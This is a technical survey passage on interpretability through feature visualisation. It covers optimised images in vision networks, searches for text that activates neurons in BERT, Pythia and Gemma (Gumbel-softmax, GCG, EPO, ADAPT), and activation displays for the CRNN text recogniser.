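People might do badly with optimised pictures because the pictures look strange to them, or because the network processes the pictures differently from natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its pictures change while its behaviour on natural images stays practically the same, and so conclude that an outside auditor shouldn't rely on the pictures. The more pressing question was whether networks that nobody has tampered with also process the pictures differently from natural images.

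For this they used an unmodified GoogLeNet and optimised pictures of its class neurons, since everyone knows what those neurons are supposed to respond to. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons along the way as photographs of cats do. The researchers ran pictures and photographs through the network and recorded the activations in each layer. To compare two images, they ranked a layer's neurons by activation for each image and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They then put the result on a scale:

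$$\text{score}=\frac{s_{\text{picture}}-s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{picture}}$ is the average agreement between a class's picture and photographs of that class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the agreement between two photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{different}}$ is the agreement between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer the agreement is 0.5 between two cat photographs and 0.3 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph. If the cat picture's average agreement with cat photographs is 0.32, its score is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another, and a score of 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

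The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes the pictures along largely different paths from photographs, so the pictures don't explain how it processes photographs. They accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in its early, low-level features. But the mismatch continues into layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects, where Geirhos and colleagues expected a good picture of a cat to resemble a cat.

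This is strong evidence against reading a class picture as a record of how the network recognises the class. It is weaker evidence about pictures of inner channels, which the check didn't cover. Fewer layers separate those channels from the input, and a curve that activates a curve detector doesn't have to resemble a whole photograph. The score also penalises a picture for leaving out anything that photographs of a class have in common. If most photographs of a bird include leaves, a picture without them loses points, even though optimisation is meant to leave out what is irrelevant.

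### What a neuron's maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about what anyone could learn from the pictures, even if the algorithm worked perfectly. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. The algorithm returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The reader then has to predict the neuron's activation for a new image.

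A reader who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ will never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no way of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule the reader uses and any neuron, another possible neuron has the same two images and the same two activations, but the rule is wrong about it by at least half the range on some input. This is true even if the reader knows that the network was trained in the ordinary way, or that the activation never falls when a pixel gets brighter.

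A network whose only input is one pixel shows why. One neuron's activation could barely rise until the pixel is almost white, then increase sharply to 1. Another's could jump almost to 1 as soon as the pixel is no longer black, then barely rise after that. Both activations are lowest for a black pixel and highest for a white one, so the two neurons have identical pictures. For a mid-grey pixel, though, one activation is close to 0 and the other is close to 1. From the pictures alone, the reader can't even tell whether an activation is nearer the top or the bottom of its range, and a further theorem proves this for neural networks in general.

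The pictures are reliable only if the neuron's activation never changes or is a straight-line function of a single input number. With two or more input numbers, they can mislead even for straight-line functions. For two pixels *p* and *q*, the neurons 0.9*p* + 0.1*q* and 0.1*p* + 0.9*q* have the same pictures, because both are lowest when both pixels are black and highest when both are white. If only *p* is white, the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the reader knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, the pictures can at least show whether a new image's activation is nearer the neuron's highest or lowest value.

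That failure depends on letting every pixel go all the way to white. If the algorithm holds the overall size of the image fixed, as in the edge-filter example, the best image is proportional to the weights, so the two neurons get visibly different pictures. A picture made under that limit therefore completely describes a neuron that only adds up weighted pixels, but the same isn't true for deeper neurons.

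The theorem concerns guarantees across every possible input, including images unlike any photograph. It shows that every neuron has a misleading twin, but not that such twins are common in trained networks. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance at the extremes, so the pictures are informative in practice. The near-chance results at the 99th percentile are what one would expect if there is no guarantee in the large range between minimum and maximum, where it matters.

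Geirhos and colleagues still say that optimised pictures are useful for analysing what goes on inside a network. They recommend using them to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods such as top examples. Researchers studying curve detectors worked this way, starting with the pictures and then running other tests.

They suggest that future work either move away from maximising activations or build networks whose structure makes the pictures trustworthy. VITAL is a step towards the first. It should do better than older methods on the layer-by-layer check, but partly because it is designed to make the picture's activations resemble those of photographs in several layers. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the other methods, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. A picture that people recognise more easily also may or may not help them predict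 what an inner channel does with photographs at the 99th percentile.

### Are images easier because people can read them at a glance?

The simplest explanation for the advantage of images over text is that human vision is very good at finding local structure in a flat picture, so a researcher can recognise fur or a curve without deliberate analysis. If this is right, people are doing much of the interpreting themselves, and the advantage could shrink as networks rely more on features that human vision doesn't pick out.

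Borowski and colleagues' results partly support this. Experience with convolutional networks made no difference to accuracy, which suggests that ordinary eyesight was enough. Four participants said that their first gut feeling about the optimised pictures was more reliable than longer thought. But a few found these pictures exhausting to understand, and people were slower with them than with photographs. People read photographs easily, and optimised pictures are easy to read only to the extent that they resemble photographs.

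People can also feel that they understand a picture when they don't. Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They took sparse features from six vision transformers and showed people an optimised picture of each feature, the nine photographs that activated it most strongly, and maps of where it was active in those photographs. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

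| Network | How it was trained | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

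People were most confident about DINOv2, the network on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least about what the features were. This shows that people can feel sure they understand a feature when they are wrong about it. Everyone saw the pictures, photographs and maps together, so the experiment can't show how much the pictures contributed.

Some researchers doubt that readability is the reason. They argue that many useful image features have no names. A person looking at an image generator's output may recognise dozens of regularities in lighting, texture and composition but have words for only a few, though photographers and painters have named some of the others. On this view, text only seems more transparent. Researchers who study language models often start with a named concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the part of the network that deals with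 it. If the model relies on a regular but unfamiliar pattern, they may dismiss it as uninterpretable. Working on images would then be good practice, because it forces researchers to deal with unnamed concepts.

The same observation can support the opposite conclusion, because language already divides the world into categories that people made for their own use. Features learned from text are therefore more likely to match human concepts than features learned from pixels.

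The clicking experiment provides some evidence about unnamed features. If they were common, people should often be able to point to a feature that they can't describe, and Colin and colleagues did find individual features like that. But when a network had a high clicking score, people also tended to agree on how to describe its features (a correlation of 0.82), and the descriptions tended to fit the images (0.84). With only six networks, these correlations are suggestive at best. The network whose features people understood best had learned from class labels, which are names that people chose. This supports a narrower version of the argument, that image classifiers are unusually readable because their training steers them towards concepts with names. However, Colin and colleagues extracted all the features using ImageNet photographs, which may have favoured the networks trained to classify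 ImageNet.

They also found that the more a network's features concentrated on small areas of the image, the better people were at pointing to and describing them. That fits the idea that people are good at reading local patterns. However, Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood that unit. Locality may therefore help to explain differences between whole networks without predicting which neurons are readable.

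The same critics give two other reasons why images are easier. One is that an image generator can be far smaller than a comparably impressive language model, so there is less to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 dollars, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards. But among the networks they tested, smaller ones weren't consistently easier to interpret, so size affects how many neurons there are to study more than how hard each one is to understand.

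The other reason is that researchers know what the output should be for some image networks. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image and then reconstructs it, so the ideal output is the original image. Nobody knows the ideal probabilities a text network should give to every possible next word. Knowing the right output makes it easier to check an account of a whole network, but that doesn't explain why GoogLeNet's pictures are readable, because GoogLeNet is a classifier and nobody knows the ideal scores for a classifier either.

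All of these experiments used image networks, so the size of the advantage images have over text remains uncertain. A fair comparison would give people the same prediction task for neurons in text networks, with optimised text and real passages as the references. It would also need to include passages that activate the neuron moderately, since a neuron's top examples can mislead in text as well.

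## Word inputs: searching for the text a neuron responds to

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) uses an example to explain why feature visualisation is hard to transfer to text. A program can turn a green pixel red in small steps, and the network can process every colour along the way, but there are no comparable steps between the words "green" and "red".

Researchers have tried two ways around the problem. Some let the algorithm blend words during the search but force it to end with real ones. This worked on a small network but was unreliable on a larger one. Others stick to real tokens and swap one at a time, using the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. The texts they find often activate a neuron more strongly than any passage in a large dataset, but people still have to work out what those texts mean.

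### How a perfect search can return the wrong word

An embedding is a list of numbers, so an algorithm can change it gradually, just as it changes pixels. But it is hard to turn the finished list back into a word.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, A and B, with embeddings (0.6, 0.6) and (2, 0). A neuron adds the two numbers in an embedding, so its activation is *x* + *y* and its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. Among inputs of a fixed length, the best one points along (1, 1), for the same reason that the best picture for the edge filter was a copy of the filter. A points in this direction, while B is 45 degrees away. A program that looks for the nearest word by angle therefore returns A, which has an activation of 1.2. The right answer is B, which has an activation of 2.0 because its greater length more than makes up for its worse direction. Choosing the nearest word by distance gives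 the same wrong answer. If the fixed length is 1, the best input is about (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.15 from A and 1.47 from B.

Image networks don't need this last step. Any grid of brightness values is a picture, so a person can look at the exact input the algorithm found. With text, the person sees a replacement, which may activate the neuron much less.

For a single token, a program can try every token in the vocabulary instead of using the gradient. The blog post *Language Model Features* describes this search on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Trying all 50,257 tokens took about two seconds, and the best tokens were not the ones that gradient methods had found for the same neurons. But each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by 50,257. At the same speed, it would take 28 hours to try every two-token text and about 160 years to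 try every three-token text. There are roughly 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens.

The post also gives a reason to distrust the words a gradient search returns. For one neuron in Llama, a language model from Meta, the search returned the word "called" five times in a row. It returned the same text for an untrained version of the model, so the text can't reveal anything Llama learned from its training data.

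### Blending words in a caption model

*Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared several ways of searching for the five real words that most activated a given neuron. The network was trained on 566,435 photograph captions and contained two GRUs, a type of recurrent network. One GRU predicted the next word of a caption, and the other predicted visual features of the photograph from its caption.

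The simplest method optimises the embeddings directly and then replaces each one with the nearest real word. Poerner and colleagues measured nearness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between an optimised embedding and the nearest word averaged 0.24, or an angle of about 76 degrees. This is much wider than the 45 degrees between word B and the best direction in the example.

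To stay closer to real words, they instead optimised the one-hot lists, which have one entry for every word in the vocabulary. If those entries can take any value, the result may be five parts "pizza" and minus three parts "horse", which is unlike anything the network received in training. A softmax prevents this by making every entry positive and making the entries sum to one. The input at each position is then a blend, say 60% "pizza" and 40% "sandwich", and its embedding is the weighted average of the two words' embeddings.

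Even so, the best blend may not include the best word. Suppose another neuron's activation is the smaller of *x* and *y*, and the vocabulary has a third word, C, with the embedding (0, 2). Word A gives an activation of 0.6, while B and C both give 0. But an equal blend of B and C is (1, 1), which gives 1. The search settles on this blend, and the program then picks either B or C, which gives an activation of 0.

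The Gumbel-softmax method moves the search gradually from blends to single words. It sets the share of word *v* to

$$p_v=\frac{\exp\big((\log q_v+g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u\exp\big((\log q_u+g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

where $q_v$ is the share that the ordinary softmax gives the word, $g_v$ is a random number and τ is the temperature. The random numbers follow the formula −log(−log *r*), with *r* drawn evenly between 0 and 1. This makes each word come out on top exactly as often as its share suggests, so a word with a share of 30% wins 30% of the draws.

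The temperature determines how much of the input the winning word gets. Suppose three words have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and 0, so that the second word wins. At a temperature of 5, the new shares are 34%, 38% and 28%. At a temperature of 1, they are 32%, 57% and 11%, and at 0.1 the second word has 99.7%. The algorithm starts with a high temperature, when many words contribute to the gradient, and lowers it slowly until each position holds almost exactly one word.

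Poerner and colleagues compared all these methods with corpus search, which takes the five-word example from the captions that activates the target most. They chose 160 neurons at random from the layer that turns the hidden state into predictions. In the hidden state, they targeted groups of neurons that tend to be active together, because a single neuron's activation levels off near its maximum and is too easy to push that high. Optimising embeddings, unrestricted lists or ordinary softmax blends did worse than corpus search. Gumbel-softmax did better than corpus search for both kinds of target in both GRUs, and all four differences were highly significant.

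For one neuron in the visual GRU, the sequence in the captions that activated it most was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The optimised text, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46. (The spelling mistakes come from the network's vocabulary.) For the neuron that predicts the word "race" in the other GRU, corpus search found "finish line at a horse", which reached 9.45, and optimisation found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which reached 13.32.

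The optimised texts reveal things that the captions don't, an advantage researchers also claim for optimised pictures. The "race" neuron responds to motorbikes as well as horses, but no top-ranked caption combined the two. Words like "a" and "and" are common in the captions but rare in the optimised texts for the visual GRU, which suggests that it ignores them. In the optimised texts for the GRU that predicts the next word, they sometimes appear exactly where grammar requires them, as in "under an" for the neuron that predicts "umbrella".

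However, Poerner and colleagues assumed that text that activates a neuron more strongly describes it better, and did not test this on readers. A reader of the pizza text can easily guess "food", but has to decide how to interpret the fangs.

### Why blends were unreliable on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied Gumbel-softmax to BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018. To make the search easier, they started it from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most. This sometimes worked. In one run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned to gibberish. In other runs, the final sentence activated the neuron less than the starting sentence had. Letting the algorithm change only one word made it succeed more often, but it still failed on some neurons.

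Bäuerle and Wexler examined why some of the searches failed. In one sentence, they tried every token in the vocabulary at the position being optimised and found that "hands" activated the neuron most. The algorithm had given "hands" a very low weight in the blend early on, and as the temperature fell, it could no longer return to that word. It ended up choosing among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. Word A in the example above would disappear in the same way, since the best blend doesn't include it.

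Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. A gradient is only useful if the activation starts to rise some distance from the peak, and here it didn't. This problem is separate from the blending, so a better temperature schedule wouldn't solve it.

The same technique worked much better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to match a whole layer's activations instead of maximising one neuron. They recorded all the activations in one layer for a sentence, then started from a random sentence and searched for an input that reproduced them. In early layers they recovered most of the original words. In later layers the search replaced some words with related ones, such as "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues". One likely reason for the improvement is that a layer provides hundreds of targets for each token, whereas a single neuron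 provides one.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far a neuron's best input is from a real word when the input can be any vector. For each of 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers, they optimised a single vector to activate it as strongly as possible, placing the vector between the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. They also tried all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary at the same position. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best tokens. The vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the embeddings of those tokens, so length doesn't explain the gap.

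The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, the similarity between "sofa" and "couch" in BERT is 0.67, and roughly half the vocabulary has a similarity to "sofa" between 0.1 and 0.2. On average, then, the optimised vectors were no closer to their nearest words than "sofa" is to a typical unrelated word. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most. The failure in the two-word example is therefore typical of these neurons, although the example itself might look contrived.

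Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words, since words produce only about 3% of the maximum possible activation. This doesn't quite follow, because BERT only receives the embeddings of real tokens, and an activation that requires an artificial vector may have little to do with how the neuron behaves on text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be the equivalent of the noisy pictures that image networks produce without a penalty. Their choice of neurons may matter too. They studied the 768 numbers that the feedforward part of each layer adds to the hidden state, and no nonlinear function acts on these numbers individually. In vision transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues got noise when they visualised similarly short lists of numbers, but readable pictures when they visualised the neurons inside the feedforward part.

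Groups of neurons gave more readable results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues found the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a single vector to activate them all. The word nearest to that vector was never the intended one with groups of 10 neurons, but it was 67% of the time with groups of 250. For "crowd", the next nearest words were "crowds", "audience" and "audiences". The test is somewhat circular, as the researchers admit, because they used the word to choose the neurons. But it shows that the method can find a word if the neurons respond to one, and it is consistent with Bäuerle and Wexler's success with whole layers. Few vectors can activate 250 neurons at once, so fewer strange solutions are possible.

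### Using the gradient only to suggest swaps

Most recent work uses real tokens instead of blends. The basic method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a text, which may be random, and computes the gradient for every entry of the one-hot list at every position. Each gradient estimates how much the activation would change if the corresponding token replaced the one at that position. For ten positions and a vocabulary the size of BERT's, a single backward calculation gives estimates for about 305,000 swaps. The algorithm shortlists the most promising tokens for each position, picks a few dozen swaps from the shortlists at random, and runs the network on each resulting text. It keeps the text with the highest measured activation and repeats the process from there.

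In the two-word example, this solves the problem. If the current word is A, the estimated effect of swapping it for B is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the embeddings:

$$(1,1)\cdot\big((2,0)-(0.6,0.6)\big)=1.4-0.6=0.8$$

The activation does rise by 0.8, from 1.2 to 2.0. The estimate is exact because this neuron only adds up its inputs. For most neurons it is an extrapolation from the current word, and other words may be too far away for it to be accurate. Suppose the neuron behaves as before until *x* reaches 1, after which every further unit of *x* lowers the activation by 1. The gradient at A is unchanged, so the estimate for B is still 2.0, but B's real activation is now 0. Running the network on each shortlisted token exposes such errors, but it can't find a good token that the estimate left off the shortlist.

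Thompson and colleagues extended GCG to favour text that reads naturally. They call their method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO. It looks for a text *t* of *n* tokens that makes

$$f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}H_i$$

as large as possible. Here $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $H_i$ is the cross-entropy of token *i*, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave that token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of one in ten has a cross-entropy of 2.3, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. The weight λ determines how much fluency counts.

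Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so EPO keeps eight texts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each text, pools them all, and chooses the best one for each λ. The searches often get stuck, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one text and rebuilds the group from that. The resulting texts range from fluent ones that activate the neuron modestly to gibberish that activates it strongly.

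### What EPO found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on texts of 12 tokens in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. They studied one neuron, in layer 10, most closely. Its optimised texts included "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and an average cross-entropy of 3.48. Another text was mostly gibberish ending in "example,", with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. Subtracting λ times the cross-entropy from the activation gives the gibberish the higher score when λ = 0.1 (9.34 to 6.99) and the fluent text the higher score when λ = 1 (3.86 to 2.00). To judge what counts as fluent, the researchers measured the cross-entropy of 12-token extracts from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train the model. The extracts averaged 3.7, and values up to about 6 were within the ordinary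 range.

This neuron responds to "for example" in various forms, including "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It responds even more strongly when a text combines several of them, as in "ie example, if". Such combinations are so rare that a search of real text would probably miss them. The optimised texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 highest activations in 500 million tokens of the Pile, at a similar level of fluency.

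The interpretation holds only for activations above about 5. Below that, many unrelated texts also activate the neuron. The same weakness appeared in the experiments on image networks.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One in layer 3 responded to words such as "modules", to numbered list items and to "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these had in common. For a neuron in layer 27, the best reasonably fluent text was "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m". This is close to ordinary English, but it is not at all obvious what the neuron responds to.

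To find out which tokens matter, the researchers tried 32 replacements at each position and measured how far the activation fell. If every replacement lowers it sharply, the activation depends on that exact token. If only some do, a range of tokens will work. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on the last few tokens, while one in layer 17 also depended on earlier ones. This analysis recovers for text part of what a person can see at a glance in a picture of fur.

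Thompson and colleagues also searched for texts that push the model's hidden state in randomly chosen directions. With no limit on fluency, EPO did better than a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only the more fluent optimised texts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, passages from the Pile did slightly better.

### Escaping from almost-right texts

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck on a text when reaching a better one requires changing two tokens at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a word made of two tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to "giraffe" and the model splits the word into "gir" and "affe". Inserting only "gir" makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the algorithm rejects it even though the full word would activate the neuron.

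In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome this by having other models periodically rewrite the text. In one version of EPO, GPT-4o receives the current texts every 50 rounds and writes variations of them. The other version, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Every 15 rounds, this version keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest activations, along with some random ones, and LLaDA rewrites the rest.

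They tested these methods on 205 sparse features from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Ordinary EPO produced a higher activation than the feature's top examples in 95.1% of cases, and EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO in 60.0%. EPO also produced a higher activation than GPT-4o alone for 97.3% of features, although GPT-4o had both the top examples and a written description of the feature.

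These figures allow for some very odd text. An average cross-entropy of 9 means that a typical token had a probability of about one in 8,000, well outside the range that Thompson and colleagues considered ordinary. Some results still corrected existing descriptions. The top examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO found that famous people from the past activate it more. Another feature's description misled GPT-4o, and EPO showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

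### ADAPT and the limits of the gradient

*ADAPT*, from February 2026, examines why these searches fail and introduces a method, also called ADAPT, to address the causes. The researchers tested it on 486 sparse features in Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose features that vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether they activate on single tokens or across a passage.

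ADAPT begins with a beam search, which needs no gradient. It starts with many single tokens, extends them with tokens that the language model considers likely, and keeps the texts with the highest activation at the last token. If the search could only add tokens at the end, it would produce "bit bit bit" for a feature that responds to "bit". ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle, which lets it improve the context before the important word.

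The best texts then go through 25 rounds of swaps. Some rounds take their candidates from the gradient, as GCG does, and others from the model's own predictions of what might come next. The program keeps three groups of texts apart so that variations on one early success don't crowd out everything else. It also introduces the fluency penalty gradually, with a weight in round *t* of

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1+e^{-s(t-t_{\text{mid}})}}$$

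where $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight rises fastest and *s* determines how abruptly it rises. The search is thus almost free at the beginning, when it most needs to explore.

The comparison included GCG, EPO and BEAST, which uses only beam search. Each figure in the table is the percentage of the 486 features for which the row's method reached a higher activation than the column's method.

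| | ADAPT | GCG | BEAST | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | – | 70.4 | 84.0 | 78.6 |
| GCG | 29.6 | – | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| BEAST | 12.8 | 43.6 | – | 50.2 |
| EPO | 21.4 | 36.8 | 49.8 | – |

GCG did well in early layers and worse in later ones, where BEAST slightly outperformed it. The two tended to fail on different features, so combining them works better than using either alone.

The table puts EPO at a disadvantage because it counts only activation, while EPO also optimises for fluency. GCG also had six independent attempts at each feature. GCG beats EPO on 63.2% of features here, but when Graham and colleagues excluded unnatural texts, EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Which method is better depends almost entirely on whether fluency matters.

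The researchers then checked how well the gradient ranks possible swaps by testing, for 50 features, which swaps from GCG's shortlist raised the activation. A token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom, although the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When the candidates came from the model's own predictions instead, many successful ones had a poor gradient ranking, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient is useful for finding an occasional big improvement, but a search that relies on it alone will miss many good tokens.

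The starting text also matters. In 62% of comparisons on 50 mostly difficult features, GCG reached a higher activation when it started from a text written by a language model than when it started from random tokens. Across three runs from the same starting text, the gap between the best and worst was typically 20% of the highest activation in the dataset. Thompson and colleagues had found an even greater spread for the "example" neuron in Pythia, with its highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 random starts. A single disappointing run is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no clear meaning.

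### Fluent text is not necessarily clearer

Researchers had added fluency penalties partly because they expected natural text to be easier to interpret. *ADAPT* tested this on 60 features with three raters, one of whom had worked on the paper. For each feature, the raters saw an explanation, the top examples and three optimised texts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. They scored each text from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

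The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's scores. In a separate test, stronger penalties led to lower activations, so they didn't help the search avoid dead ends either. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than the others. GCG texts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), and the large majority of those that exceeded the highest activation in the dataset were clear.

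This differs from images, where a search without a penalty fills the picture with meaningless noise. The likely reason is that every part of an optimised text is already a real token, whereas a noisy picture has no readable parts. The word order in "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" is nonsense, but each word still has its usual meaning, so a reader can look for what the words have in common.

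The raters had the explanation and the top examples in front of them, so the study shows that people can recognise a pattern in the texts when they know what to look for, but not that they could discover it from the texts alone. A prediction task like the one Borowski and colleagues used for image networks would be a harder test. *ADAPT* doesn't include one, so a high activation and a good rating don't establish whether the optimised text adds anything to the examples.

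### What remains difficult

Researchers can now find highly activating text even though text is discrete. Token swaps remove the need to turn vectors back into words, and a beam search reduces the dependence on the gradient. For a single neuron, searching text is also not clearly slower than generating an image. An EPO run on Pythia took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and runs on Gemma took about 80 seconds, while VITAL needs two to three minutes to draw a picture for an inner neuron of an image classifier.

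Optimising a text for every feature would take a long time. *ADAPT* used sets of about 16,000 features per layer. At 80 seconds per feature, one layer would take 15 days on one processor, and all 26 layers of Gemma would take over a year. A search through a dataset is also slow, but a single run records the activations of thousands of features. Optimisation therefore suits researchers who want to study a few particular features or find a text that no dataset is likely to contain. For example, ADAPT can look for a text that activates two features at once. Given one feature for Marvel films and another for magnets, it produced a text containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is the hero of the Iron Man films).

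The text that a search finds is also easier to interpret for sparse features than for neurons, but most of the successes have come from small models. A search for the text that activates a feature most strongly still misses all the text that activates it moderately.

The most basic remaining limit is length. The searches in Pythia used 12 tokens and *ADAPT* used 10, which is enough for a feature that responds to "bit" or to the topic of magnets, but not for one whose activation depends on a name forty words earlier. A longer text would give the algorithm more positions to search and the reader more words that might be irrelevant.

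## Text recognition (OCR): a picture goes in, a sequence comes out

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns pictures of text, such as a photograph of a shop sign, into characters. Because the input is an image, researchers don't have to convert an optimised embedding back into a word. However, a neuron may still depend on what appears elsewhere in the sequence.

Shi, Bai and Yao (2015) describe CRNN, a text recogniser that handles both the picture and the sequence in one network. Its first layers are those of an image network, its later layers are recurrent, and a fixed rule turns their output into a word.

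### From pixels to columns

CRNN takes in a greyscale image 32 pixels high. Seven convolutional layers, with pooling between them, reduce the height to one row and a width of 100 pixels to 25 columns. The last layer has 512 channels, so each column is a list of 512 numbers. The columns keep the image's left-to-right order. Two of the pooling layers shrink only the height, which leaves enough columns for most English words.

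The filters in the first layer cover 3 by 3 pixels, the same size as the edge filter worked out by hand earlier, so the best picture for each is its nine weights. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, a neuron in the second convolutional layer takes in 8 by 8 pixels and one in the third takes in 18 by 18. A letter in a ten-letter word is about ten pixels wide, so optimised pictures should show strokes and parts of letters for the second layer and whole letters for the third. This is an inference from the architecture, since Shi and colleagues published no pictures of their filters.

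By the same arithmetic, each of the 25 columns has a receptive field about 46 pixels wide, which covers more than four letters of a ten-letter word. Neighbouring letters can therefore affect a column even before it reaches the recurrent layers, though Luo and colleagues' work on receptive fields suggests that the middle of the field matters most.

### Recurrent neurons and activation strips

The recurrent part passes over the columns once from left to right and once from right to left, and combines the two hidden states at every column. A second layer repeats this on the results. Information from neighbouring columns helps because a wide letter may spread over several columns, and because some letters are hard to recognise on their own. Shi and colleagues give the example of "il", where comparing the heights of the two letters is easier than recognising each separately.

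In the first recurrent layer, a left-to-right neuron at column 12 depends on columns 1 to 12, and a right-to-left neuron there depends on columns 12 to 25. In the second layer, every neuron can depend on the whole image.

Input optimisation would still run on these neurons. Training already sends gradients from the recurrent layers back into the convolutional ones, and the same calculation can continue to the pixels. But the resulting picture would be harder to interpret. For example, a neuron might be active on an "l" only when an "i" comes before it. The picture that maximises its activation at column 12 would contain something like an "l" near that column and something like an "i" to its left. A reader would have to work out which shape the neuron detects, which one is context, and whether their order matters.

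An activation strip is a more natural display. A program runs a real word image through the network, records one neuron's activation at each of the 25 columns, and draws the values as a row of shaded cells under the image. If the cells are dark under every "e", the neuron may respond to that letter. If only the last cells are dark, it may respond to the end of the word. The strip shows where the neuron is active but not why, so the next step is to change a neighbouring letter and compare the two strips.

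Shi and colleagues show no optimised images or activation strips for their recurrent neurons. The mixing of letter and context and the alignment between strip and image both follow from the network's architecture.

### From column scores to a word

At each column, the network gives a probability to every character and to an extra "blank" label, meaning that no new character belongs there. These probabilities can also form a strip, with one row for each label. This output is the easiest part of the network to read because we know in advance what each row stands for.

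To get a word, the program takes the most probable label in each column, merges neighbouring repeats and then removes the blanks. If a hyphen stands for the blank, "cc-aa-t" becomes "c-a-t" and then "cat". The blank also makes double letters possible, since the program merges "ll" into "l" but turns "l-l" into "ll".

Many label sequences reduce to the same word, and the word's probability is the sum over all of them:

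$$p(\text{word})=\sum_{\pi\,\to\,\text{word}}\ \prod_{t} y_t(\pi_t)$$

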